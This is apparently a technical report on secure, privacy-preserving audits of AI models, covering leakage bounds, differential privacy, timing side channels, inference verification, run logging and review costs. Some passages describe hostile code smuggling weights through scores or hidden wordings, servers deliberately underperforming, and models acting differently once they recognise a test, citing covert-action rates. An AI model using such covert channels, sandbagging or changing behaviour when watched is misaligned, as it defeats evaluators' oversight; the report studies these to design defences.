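Suppose an attacker is trying to guess a secret that has N equally likely values. Without help, the attacker succeeds with probability 1/N. If the gate can release K different results, the attacker has one best guess for each result, so the probability of success rises to at most K/N. A K-fold increase amounts to log₂ K bits of leakage. Smith proves that a program that uses no random numbers leaks exactly this much.

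Random numbers do not raise the limit. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, use an earlier result on the worst-case leakage of any program with secret *x* and output *y*, which is

log₂ Σ_*y* max_*x* *p*(*y* | *x*)

Each of the K terms in the sum is a probability, so the sum cannot exceed K. After *n* runs there are at most Kⁿ possible sequences of results, so each sequence carries at most *n* log₂ K bits.

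The bound holds no matter what the test code does or how it obtained the secret, so nobody has to read that code. The gate needs only a few lines of code to enforce the bound. The table applies the bound to the running example, in which the weights are 1.12 trillion bits and each token comes from a vocabulary of 128,000.

| What leaves the enclave | Bits per audit | Audits needed to carry the weights | Audits needed to carry a 256-bit key |
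|---|---|---|---|
| A count from 0 to 2,000 | About 11 | About 102 billion | 24 |
| 2,000 separate pass or fail marks | 2,000 | 560 million | 1 |
| 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each | About 17 million | About 66,000 | 1 |

The weights as a whole are safe in every row. Stealing even a copy with 4 bits per parameter through the free-text answers would take more than 16,000 audits.

A bound that protects the weights may give a small secret no protection. Twenty-four counts could carry a whole encryption key, and in practice 20 would be enough, because they would leave only about 110 billion possible keys for a computer to try. The core can keep its keys away from the test code, but other short secrets are harder to hide. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, even the size of a model's weights or serving code can be highly sensitive. A single count could reveal the number of parameters to the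 nearest billion, for any model with up to 2 trillion. The harness therefore has to keep such secrets out of the test code's reach.

Averages can hide this danger. Smith describes a program that reveals its entire secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. By Shannon entropy, the usual average measure of information, about seven-eighths of the secret stays hidden. Counting the possible results is cruder but safer, because it bounds the worst case.

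### Formats, rounding, budgets and review

The simplest control is a fixed format. The gate should read the submitted number and write it out again itself. Otherwise the choice between 1640, 01640 and 1640.0 could pass extra information, even though all three mean the same number. A pass rate stored as a 64-bit floating-point number could carry up to 64 bits, almost six times as many as the count it is calculated from.

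An evaluator who receives only a single number can't tell what went wrong. In the Cambridge prototype, for instance, the score alone would not have shown that many answers were unreadable. The policy could also allow the number of unreadable answers to be released, which would reveal another 11 bits but seems worthwhile.

If the evaluator needs the full answers, the core can release the copies it made while passing them from the model server to the test code. The test code then cannot replace an answer with something else. A crafted prompt might still take over the server and make it write weights into its answers, so the 17 million bits remain the limit.

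Rounding the count to the nearest 20, or one percentage point, reduces the possible results to 101 values, or 6.7 bits. The audit loses little precision, because a score of 1,640 already has a standard error of about 17 if the 2,000 prompts are a sample of all the questions the evaluator might have asked. But rounding also adds little secrecy, since 39 rounded counts could carry the 256-bit key. Publishing only whether the model passed a threshold reduces the leak to one bit, as in the yes-or-no answers proposed for auditor-in-a-box, but readers then cannot tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

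Because leaks add up, the parties also need a budget that covers all runs. A limit of 128 bits for one set of weights would allow 11 exact counts. All evaluators would have to share this budget, because two of them could otherwise combine their results to exceed it. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) makes the same point about databases, where nobody can query the data again once the budget is used up. In an audit, the developer would then have to refuse further tests of that model, including tests for a danger that nobody had thought of when the budget was set.

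A core that shuts down after every audit cannot keep track of how much of the budget earlier audits used. The developer can keep the count, because it has to encrypt the weights for each new enclave anyway. If several parties have to rely on the count, another enclave can keep it. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses this arrangement to analyse data from people's devices. A key service in its own confidential virtual machine checks the attestation of any program that requests data, and releases the key only if the policy allows another use. This works across many runs, but the key service becomes part of the trusted computing base.

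People can also review the output before it leaves. A reviewer can spot an obvious mistake, such as a block of raw weights in a text file. But 2,000 answers of 500 tokens come to roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. A reviewer is also unlikely to notice a well-designed hidden code. A program that can choose between two equally natural wordings once in each answer can hide 2,000 bits in ordinary text.

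Human review also gives the reviewer power over the result. A reviewer who works for the developer would see the answers and could withhold an embarrassing score on the pretext of protecting secrets. A fixed format works better when the result is a count, while human review makes more sense for written findings, which no fixed format can capture.

### Adding noise

Rounding and budgets limit the total leak. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about any one record, by adding random noise. A randomised program *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of results,

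Pr[*M*(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the running example, a record is the model's mark on one prompt, and changing one mark changes the count by 1. The core can satisfy the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, changing one mark makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely, and the noise shifts the count by no more than 30 passes about 95% of the time. The uncertainty from having only 2,000 prompts is slightly larger, so the audit loses some precision but remains useful. The core can round the noisy count and limit it to the range 0 to 2,000 without weakening the guarantee.

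Alvim and colleagues show how this relates to the count of bits. For *u* records with *v* possible values each, an ε-differentially private result leaks at most

*u* log₂ (*v*e^ε / (*v* − 1 + e^ε))

bits. With 2,000 marks, two values and ε = 0.1, that is about 141 bits, a much looser limit than the 11 bits that the format already imposes. For one mark, the same formula gives only 0.07 bits. Noise is therefore worth adding to protect individual marks, but the format does more to limit the total.

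Noise protects the weights much less than it protects individual records, each of which moves the score only slightly. Hostile test code that could read one bit of the weights could submit a score of 0 or 2,000 depending on that bit, and an error of 30 would not hide the difference. By using scores about 60 apart in that range, it could send roughly 5 bits per audit with few errors.

The guarantee for single marks also fails if the test code computes the total, since it could make the whole total depend on prompt 17. The databases that Haeberlen and colleagues studied run untrusted code on one record at a time, and trusted code combines the results. But in one of them, PINQ, the untrusted code could set a shared variable when it found a certain record and then change its output for every later one. An audit core would have to score each answer in a fresh sandbox, accept only 0 or 1, and add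 up the scores itself. This would rule out scoring rules that compare answers with each other.

The repeated-question trick from the small test language still works against this design. If the evaluator asks one question 512 times, the model's answer to it changes the count by 512, and noise designed to hide a change of 1 is too small to hide it. Protecting all the copies together would require 512 times as much noise, which would obscure the score.

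Repetition weakens the protection as well. The ε values of separate runs add up, so 20 audits at 0.1 have a total ε of 2. At that level, a result can be up to 7.4 times as likely under one mark as under the other. Someone who could repeat the same audit indefinitely could average out the noise.

The noise generator becomes part of the core that reviewers have to check, and implementing the textbook formula is not enough to make it secure. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) reports attacks on several widely used implementations, with success rates of up to 92.56%. Some of the attacks exploited the way computers store fractions. Implementations that used whole numbers avoided this problem but took longer to draw some values than others, so anyone who timed them could estimate the noise and subtract it.

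### Time, size, errors and early stopping

Outsiders can learn from more than the result, such as how long a query takes. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a query that always returns zero, but takes an hour if a certain person has watched adult films and less than a second otherwise. Anyone who can time the query learns whether that person has watched them.

These extra channels can carry more information than the official one. If an audit may last up to an hour and an observer can time its end to the millisecond, there are 3.6 million possible finishing times. The finishing time can therefore carry about 22 bits, twice as many as the count.

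A simple time limit does not help much, because code can also signal by finishing early, by crashing, or by using so much memory that later steps slow down. Haeberlen and colleagues' own system, Fuzz, gives the untrusted code a fixed time for each record. The system waits if the code finishes early, and stops it and uses a default value if it runs over. Queries take longer, but the remaining variation in their running time was about the time a processor needs to handle one timer interrupt. Other researchers later broke Fuzz's protection with extremely small numbers that slow down a processor's arithmetic.

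If answers average 50 tokens but the policy allows 500, making every answer take as long as a 500-token one would multiply the model's running time by about ten. Releasing the result at a fixed time, as already suggested for the model server, adds less time, but it works only if nobody outside can see when each answer ends. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) instead extends the privacy definition to cover a program's running time.

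Errors need similar treatment. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes attacks on Chorus, a differentially private database system that Uber released. The attackers made queries run slowly or fail depending on the data, which let them recover millions of values exactly with a privacy budget below ε = 1. An audit gate should therefore replace every crash, time-out and malformed result with the same message, "no result". That adds one possible output to the existing 2,001. A default score, such as zero, would hide the failure completely but mislead the public about the model. The same amount should also be deducted from the budget before every run. If the deduction depended on what the code found, a refusal to run the next audit could reveal a secret.

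Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. Bell-Clark and colleagues found that one of their enclaves sent 190 bytes after a certain user's record if the user had an Android phone, and 217 if the user had an iPhone. An attacker could prepare the other records so that only this user's phone affected the length. The host could also see when an enclave requested more memory, which happened when its table of results reached a certain number of distinct entries.

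Google's team now pads the messages by a random amount and has proposed randomising when tables grow. An audit core's task is easier because its record always has the same fields. It can send a message of constant length and reserve all its memory before the secrets arrive.

Other signals are harder to remove. An attacker with full control of the host can force an AMD confidential virtual machine to reveal which memory pages it uses. The attacker can also see when the encrypted contents of a location change, because the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext. Hostile test code could therefore send a message by changing a byte or leaving it alone. Bell-Clark and colleagues list these channels, along with message timing, as open research problems, and the output gate has no effect on them.

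### How Ryoan confines untrusted services

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu et al., 2016) describes a system built around several of these rules. The system lets people send private data to services they do not trust, such as a spam filter or a genetic test, and runs each service in a sandbox inside an SGX enclave.

Under Ryoan, a service may load its databases and initialize freely, but once it receives private data it loses access to the network and the disk. It reads the entire input before it starts, and can write only to temporary files in the enclave's memory. The output's length is a fixed function of the input's length, so Ryoan pads shorter outputs and cuts off longer ones. Ryoan then restores the service to its state before the request, so that nothing from one person's data can affect the next output.

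The reset matters because small leaks accumulate. An email filter that kept its memory could find a password in one message and reveal it over the next hundred. Restoring a saved state is also much faster than starting again. The virus scanner in the experiments took about 24 seconds to load but less than 10 milliseconds to reset. An audit core could use the same method to get a fresh sandbox for each of its 2,000 answers.

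Ryoan limits leaks through running time less completely than leaks through output size. Hunt and colleagues explain that a fixed running time would close the timing channel, but they left building it to future work. They also discuss allowing a few set durations, and with eight of these a program can reveal three bits per request. They warn against giving a program random numbers if it may see the same data repeatedly, because it could use them to pick a different bit of the input to reveal each time until the whole input had leaked. Test code rarely needs random numbers, and an evaluator who wants them can include a fixed list with the prompts.

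Ryoan slowed image recognition by 27%, email filtering by 48%, translation by 91% and genetic analysis by 419%. The 100% figure for genetic data given earlier covers only the sandbox and encryption. The rest of the 419% comes mainly from resets and entering the enclave, which add a large share of the time when each request takes only about a millisecond. These figures are partly simulated because the necessary version of SGX was not yet available. In an audit, the model's own computation would usually take far longer than the scoring, so even a fivefold slowdown of the scoring code would add little to the total time.

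However, an audit cannot rely on Ryoan's output rules alone. Ryoan returns the output to the person who supplied the data, so the output is allowed to contain that person's secrets. An audit sends its result to the other party, so the gate has to restrict the result's contents as well as fix its length.

### How INTCC tracks information

All these rules suit a test that runs once from start to finish, but an evaluator investigating a model's internals may want to look at one result before choosing the next step. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, designed a system for this kind of work. The analyst's code runs in one compartment and the private data stays in another. For each operation, the code sends a request across the boundary and usually gets back only a random identifier for the result.

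INTCC gives every piece of data one of five labels:

| Label | What has to happen before release |
|---|---|
| High sensitivity | Raw data; stays inside |
| Transformation | Mask or remove identifying details |
| Aggregation | Average over a batch |
| Noise injection | Add differentially private noise |
| Low sensitivity | Nothing; may leave |

A result takes the most sensitive label among its inputs, so adding a public number to a secret one gives a secret number. Only functions on an approved list can lower a label, and only data with the lowest label can leave, through a single exit. In an audit, the activations could start with the most sensitive label, and an approved function could turn them into one noisy average.

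INTCC also records each operation and puts a hash of the record in the attestation. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof showing that the record follows the policy, without revealing the operations. An evaluator could use the proof to show the developer that it had followed the policy, while keeping its methods secret. The proof took about nine seconds in each test that measured it.

Compared with running the same work in a single enclave, INTCC added less than 5% to the time for fine-tuning language models, and less than 1% in longer runs with large models. Data analysis took 6% to 17% longer. In the team's tests, INTCC blocked every attempt to print private data, save it to a file or send it over the network.

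The approved functions are less trustworthy than the labels. The function that removes names and other identifying details missed about 4% of them in a test on 5,000 samples, yet its output would have been allowed to leave. The labels record which steps the data has been through but not how many bits have left, so an audit would also need a limit on that number. Bing and colleagues leave signals sent through timing and early termination out of scope.

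Label tracking adds a lot of code to a core that has to stay small. INTCC has only about 3,200 lines of Python, but the compartment that enforces its rules also contains the libraries that process the data, such as PyTorch. An ordinary test doesn't need label tracking, because the gate can treat everything from the sandbox as secret and check only the final number. Label tracking is worth considering for interactive work, where a simple gate would let the evaluator see almost nothing.

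### What the results tell the developer

The results can also leak information about the evaluator's prompts. Bucknall and colleagues argue that when evaluators lack privacy, it is difficult to fully trust their independence or their findings. The capacity bound applies to this leak too. A single published count reveals at most 11 bits about the prompts, while separate counts for ten categories of 200 prompts each could reveal up to 77 bits.

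A hostile model server can send signals only by changing its own score. If it can predict which prompts it will be marked as passing, it can send 5 bits by deliberately failing up to 31 of them, so that the number of passes leaves a chosen remainder when divided by 32. This lowers its score by at most 1.6 percentage points and could tell the developer which of 32 suspected topics the test covers. If the gate rounds the number of passes to the nearest 20, sending the same message could mean losing 620 passes. Rounding therefore protects the prompts from the server much better than it protects the weights from test code, which can submit any number.

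Even if the server is honest, a developer can also learn about the prompts by submitting several versions of a model. If two versions differ only in whether they answer chemistry questions, the difference between their scores shows roughly how many of the prompts concern chemistry. The choice of versions matters, as Smith shows by comparing two kinds of one-bit question for finding a secret number. Asking "is it *g*?" *k* times, with a different *g* each time, divides the possibilities into at most *k* + 1 groups, whereas asking "is it larger than *g*?" can divide them into 2ᵏ. A developer who chooses its versions well could likewise learn much faster than one who resubmits each new release.

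Evaluators therefore need a budget for each set of prompts, just as developers need one for each set of weights, and have to write new prompts when the budget runs out. They can also send different results to different recipients. The core could encrypt the 2,000 individual marks for the evaluator and publish only a rounded count. A developer who wants to fix the failures will still ask to see some of the prompts that caused them. The evaluator can release a few and retire them from later tests.

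## Ensuring that the results mean what they say

A signed score of 1,640 is good evidence about a model only if four claims are true: the recorded tests ran on the recorded weights, nothing altered the result, the parties reported every run, and the score measures what the evaluator says it measures. The core can guarantee the second claim, but it can only help with the first and third and can do very little about the fourth.

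| Claim | What the core establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| These tests ran on these weights | It loaded files with the recorded hashes and delivered the prompts | Whether the model server used those weights |
| Nothing altered the result | The signed number is the one that passed the output gate | Nothing, if the core and the chip are sound |
| The parties reported every run | Each record describes one run | Whether other runs took place |
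| The score measures what the evaluator says | Which scoring code ran | Whether the code, the prompts and the model's behaviour support the conclusion |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes a similar distinction for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant proposals. Attestation can show that the declared model applied the declared scoring rubric to an unaltered proposal, but not that the rubric is good. In an audit, scoring code that ignored all 2,000 answers and submitted 1,900 as the result would still get a valid signature.

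### Checking the answers against the weights

To catch a model server that answers from a different model, the core can reproduce some of the answers using a second program, a reference server that both sides trust. Rerunning the original server would not help, because it could use the wrong model both times. The reference server can be slow and simple, since it only has to check a sample. If the model's architecture is secret, a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the reference server's code.

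The core should pick the sample at random after the answers are final. If a fraction *q* of the answers are false, a sample of *n* contains at least one of them with probability of about

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 200 false answers among 2,000, a sample of 30 includes at least one about 96% of the time.

But honest answers can also differ from one run to the next. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A GPU adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. The differences are usually tiny, but if two possible next tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

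Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a large open model received the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The main cause was that the number of requests in each batch varied. With new software that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, an open-source model server.

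An audit has an advantage over a public service here, because the core sends all the requests and can always group them the same way. The core should also start every run from the same state, with empty caches and a fixed random seed. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not rounding.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that one model's standard prompt template inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the changed date alone made answers to as many as 37.6% of the prompts differ between GPUs, and the effect looked just like hardware noise.

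Fixing all this may still not make outputs reproducible. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that only 16 of 20 repeated inferences on a GPU, with the same model and input, matched the original token for token. The paper attributes the differences to the order of floating-point operations but does not identify which part of the software caused them.

### How much tolerance a second run needs

Changing the hardware makes the differences larger. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always at temperature 0. With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of scores was 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On AIME'24, a much shorter mathematics test, it was 9 points for one reasoning model. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared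 on both tests.

If each prompt varies independently, the pass rate on a 2,000-prompt test should vary about half as much as on MATH500, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 passes. Two honest runs could then easily differ by 28 passes. A check that compared only the totals would have to accept such a difference, so a dishonest server could add about two dozen passes unnoticed.

Better arithmetic can reduce the tolerance. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in a model's linear layers, which do most of the computation. The results were identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia GPUs in all seven test cases, while Yuan and colleagues' 32-bit method achieved this in none of them. However, Cooper and colleagues' method does not cover other parts of the model, such as attention, so it does not guarantee identical answers.

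Comparing individual tokens leaves a cheat much less room than comparing totals. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, give a reference server the prompt and the finished answer together. It can process them three to five times as fast as it could write the answer, because it handles many tokens at once. At each position, the model gives every possible token *i* a raw score ℓ_*i*. The sampling software adds a random number *g*_*i*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest sum. The reference server uses the same seed, so it gets the same random numbers. If the answer contains token *t*, the discrepancy is

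δ = max_*i* (ℓ_*i* + *Tg*_*i*) − (ℓ_*t* + *Tg*_*t*)

δ is zero if the reference server would have picked the same token, and usually small if rounding decided a near tie. A different model or a hidden instruction should produce larger values. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could tell a model from its 4-bit copy almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or about six answers in the running example. It worked less well when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, because the threshold then had to be looser. For one model, this made a small change in temperature hard to detect. An audit should therefore run the reference server on the same type of GPU as the developer's server.

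If the reference enclave is too small for the whole model, it can check the computation in pieces. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the provider records hashes of the intermediate results between groups of layers. The client picks some groups at random, and an enclave recomputes them. If someone has tampered with 100 of 1,000 pieces, checking ten finds the tampering about 65% of the time. Swapping the entire model would affect every piece, so a single check should reveal it. 16-bit arithmetic is also a problem here, because it needs a tolerance large enough to hide some attacks. Using 32 bits made the differences between honest computations 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

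Cryptographic proofs could replace the trusted reference server, but they are still far too slow. *Seal, Then Sample* puts one proved inference with a 70-billion-parameter model at about 13.9 hours. At that rate, 2,000 inferences would take more than three years on the same machine.

### Counting every run

A score can be correct and still mislead if the developer has hidden worse ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this problem on Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

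Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even when the models are equally good, because the top score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so chance could easily explain the gap.

The standard error in the running example is about 17 passes. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors, the best result would be about 34 passes too high on average, even though its signed record would be valid.

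The remedy is a public log that covers every run, including those that fail:

1. Before decrypting the prompts, the core sends the log a start entry with the developer's name and the hashes of the weights, test content and release policy.
2. The log gives the run the next number and returns a signed receipt. The core does not continue without it.
3. When the run ends, the core sends the log the signed result, or "no result", before either party can see it.

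A reader who finds run 27 can look for the 26 before it. A start entry without a matching end entry shows that someone stopped the run or withheld its result.

The counter, like the budget for leaked information, has to be kept outside a core that shuts down after each audit. If the core saved the number to disk, the machine's operator could restore an older copy. Bicakci recommends a log in which anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry, along with timestamps from an independent authority. Schnabl and colleagues also use a log, but their published protocols leave out the protection against replayed messages that a real system would need.

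Readers should be able to search the log by developer and test. Each of the 27 variants would have different weights and therefore a different hash, so someone who searched only for the published model's hash would find one run and miss the others.

Developers may have good reasons to test unfinished models in private, so the log could show the number of runs immediately and the individual scores later. But the log only counts runs that use the harness, and a developer can still prepare for the audit outside it with its own questions. This is one more reason to keep the real prompts secret.

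### Checking the scoring code

The scoring code can give wrong marks even when the core adds them up itself. Three checks can catch this without showing the developer the code before the audit.

Planting questions with known answers is an old way to check someone else's work. Jin and colleagues mention volunteer computing projects that used such tasks to reduce errors by participants. An audit core can mix prepared answers with the model's own, check whether the scoring code marks them correctly, and leave those marks out of the total. The prepared answers have to look like real ones, or dishonest code could mark only the prepared ones correctly. Both sides should contribute some. The developer would probably include good answers with unusual wording, while the evaluator might include refusals and answers that only sound right.

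Planted questions can also reveal whether the model or its server is deliberately underperforming. If the developer's public model reliably answers a set of easy questions and the audited model fails many of them, the evaluator has reason to investigate. This is weaker evidence than a wrong mark, since the two models may really differ.

A second scorer offers a broader check. The core already has copies of the answers, so it can pass them to another sandbox containing a scoring program that different people wrote from the same rules. The core should compare the two scorers' marks answer by answer, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. On multiple-choice questions, any disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. When the scorers have to judge how harmful an answer is, some disagreement is normal, and the parties should decide beforehand how much to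 accept. The scorers also need to be independent, because they may make the same mistakes if both use the same language model.

After the audit, the evaluator can publish its scoring code. If the earlier record includes a separate hash of that code, anyone can then hash the published version and check that the two match. If publication would spoil future tests, an independent reviewer could read the code in confidence instead.

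The evaluator should also commit to its rules in advance. In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes before the evaluations begin, so it cannot quietly change the standard afterwards. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep this list, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

### How a false score gets through

Suppose a model answers 1,640 questions correctly, refuses another 200 and gets the rest wrong. A bug in the scoring code counts refusals as passes, so the core signs a score of 1,840. All the hashes and signatures are valid. The log shows a single run, and the reference server confirms that the answers came from the right model. Repeating the audit gives 1,840 again.

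A dishonest server could also get the same score by using a better model for 200 questions that the real model would have failed. Different checks would catch this.

| Check | Bug counts 200 refusals as passes | Server uses another model for 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Misses it | Misses it |
| Public log of runs | Misses it | Misses it |
| Second run with the same software | Misses it | Misses it |
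| Reference server checks 30 random answers | Misses it | Very likely catches it |
| Prepared answers with known marks | Catches it if they include a refusal | Misses it |
| Second scorer | Catches it, with 200 disagreements | Misses it |
| Published scoring code | Readers can find it later | Misses it |

A very short answer might not contain enough tokens for the reference server to identify which model wrote it. If a sampled answer looks suspicious, the core can check more answers.

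A failed check should appear in the signed record next to the score. If it cancelled the run instead, a developer who expected a bad result could make its server fail the check on purpose. The release policy has to account for this extra output, since the number of disagreements between scorers can reveal information, as the score can.

### From the tested weights to the model in use

Customers want to know about the model they are using, which may not be the one the evaluator tested. Singh and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena could not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard was the one available to the public.

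The strongest solution is to run the public service in an enclave too and compare its weights with the audited hash, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. But matching weights don't rule out new instructions, filters or tools, or different software running the same weights. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and often prevented its service from choosing the most likely token. They also cite tests of companies offering the open model Kimi K2, in which some services' tool use was only 61–72% similar to a reference version's.

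Without an enclave, outsiders can compare the public service's answers with those of the audited model. If the model is secret, a separate enclave could hold the audited weights and report only how closely the answers match. These spot checks can reveal a large change, but they may miss one that affects only a few unusual requests. Their results also go out of date whenever the company updates its service.

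### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

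It is less clear how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when thoughts about being tested were removed from its written reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

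The checks on the weights and the scoring code cannot detect this problem, because the right model did give those answers. Some features of the harness could make a test easier to recognise. A fixed date helps make runs repeatable, but an obviously wrong date is a clue. The model server can also detect that it has no network connection and could pass this to the model in a hidden instruction. The reference server should detect the hidden instruction, but not a clue in the prompt.

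Evaluators can make their prompts look more like ordinary use, and with access to the model's internals they can try to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. Li and colleagues' software also measures how easily models recognise a particular set of tests. An evaluator could publish that figure with the score, but it would have to make the measurement on its own machines or in an enclave, because sending the secret prompts to another company's model would expose them.

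## How much review work the division saves

Dividing the harness should save work because people have to review the core only when it changes, instead of before every audit. How much work it saves depends on how often the core changes and how carefully people would otherwise have reviewed the whole harness.

### A simple cost model

Suppose the evaluator releases new test content N times a year, and the core's maintainers release a new core *k* times. Let C be the cost of reviewing the core, T the cost of reviewing one release of test content, and P the cost of checking its release policy. In an undivided harness, every content release changes the measured software, so the parties review all of it again. The yearly cost is

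N(C + T)

In a divided harness, they review the core *k* times. For each content release, the developer checks only the policy, and the evaluator checks its own content. The yearly cost is

*k*C + N(P + T)

Suppose a harness has 24 content releases and two core releases a year, and C, T and P are 60, 5 and 1 person-days. Reviewing the undivided harness takes 24 × 65 = 1,560 person-days a year. Reviewing the divided one takes 2 × 60 + 24 × 6 = 264, about a sixth as much. These inputs are invented, although Trail of Bits also spent 60 person-days on its first review of WhatsApp's system.

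### If reviewers read only the changes

The figure of 1,560 is based on reviewers reading the same unchanged core 24 times, which few would do. With reproducible builds, they could confirm that only the test code had changed and read just that code.

A fairer comparison has one full review of the core in the first year. Each later core release costs U, the price of reading the changes. In the undivided harness, each content release also costs I, the price of checking how the new test code interacts with everything around it. The first-year costs are then

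undivided: C + (*k* − 1)U + N(T + I)
divided: C + (*k* − 1)U + N(T + P)

The division now saves only N(I − P). With U at 10 person-days and the other inputs unchanged, the result depends entirely on I:

| Checking interactions, per release | Undivided | Divided | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 214 days | 214 days | None |
| 3 days | 262 days | 214 days | 18% |
| 10 days | 430 days | 214 days | 50% |

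A careful reviewer would probably need more than a day, because a single new line of Python can replace a function that the old code relies on. Someone who reads only the changed lines could miss this.

The totals also don't show that only the evaluator reads its test code in the divided harness. In the undivided harness, the developer has to read that code, which takes 120 days a year in the example and reveals how the test works. For an evaluator with secret scoring rules, keeping the code from the developer probably matters more than the days saved.

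Some work remains the same in both designs. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck but do not say how much time each takes. If legal work took 10 person-days per release, it would add 240 days to both totals and reduce the saving from 18% to just under 10%. A stable core might also reduce legal work, because one agreement could specify the core's measurement and the permitted release policies and cover a whole year of audits.

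### Security patches and a stable core

In the model, the core changes only twice a year, but a real core has to change whenever someone finds a serious flaw in it. Gloria Z argues that once a vulnerability in the trusted software has a patch, everyone should immediately treat older versions as insecure.

Wasmtime, the WebAssembly runtime that Fastly uses, shows how often this can happen. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) reports that its maintainers and several partner organisations found a significant set of vulnerabilities after searching it for three weeks in early 2026 with new AI tools. The resulting release addressed 12 advisories, and *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) lists two of them as critical flaws that could let a program escape its sandbox.

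The April fixes appeared in version 24.0.7, among others. A later flaw, which let programs escape their assigned folders, required version 24.0.13, according to RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026). This old branch of Wasmtime had six more patch releases after 24.0.7 within the year, though not every patch release fixes a security flaw.

If the parties reviewed the whole core eight times a year, the divided harness in the first example would take 624 person-days to review instead of 264. At 24 core releases a year, it would take slightly more work to review than the undivided harness. Frequent patches would require much less work if the parties read only the changes, and an undivided harness containing the same runtime would need those patches too.

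A core with few features can also avoid some flaws. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* advisory, one of the two critical flaws affects only 64-bit Arm chips running programs with 64-bit memory, and only when the user has turned off a default protection. The other is in Winch, an alternative compiler. A core for Intel or AMD chips that used neither Winch nor file access would have avoided both, as well as the later file-system flaw, but its maintainers would still have had to read each advisory to find out.

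When a flaw does affect the core, the parties can stop testing until both have reviewed the fix. This would be a reasonable default unless a model's release depends on the result, since an audit, unlike a chat service, can usually wait. If they continue testing, they must either use software with a known flaw or trust a patch they have had little time to read.

### What a professional review covers

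The model treats a review as complete, but commercial reviews cover selected parts of a system. In 2025 ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days on Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing phone users' data in the cloud without exposing it to Google's staff. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, divide the time into 21 days on the architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation, 44 on other components, and 15 on the public report. They are unusually open about the limits of their work:

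| Part of the system | What the consultants did | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| AMD-based confidential-computing platform | Nothing; it was out of scope | The whole platform |
| Encryption between Google's servers | Checked that other code used it correctly | The encryption software itself |
| More than 370 connected services | Looked briefly for privacy problems | What some services do, because links to their definitions led nowhere |
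| Crash reports | Watched over a shared screen as Google made three programs crash | Whether any other program handles user data |
| Administrators' access rules | Judged whether the rules seemed reasonable | Whether the system enforces them |
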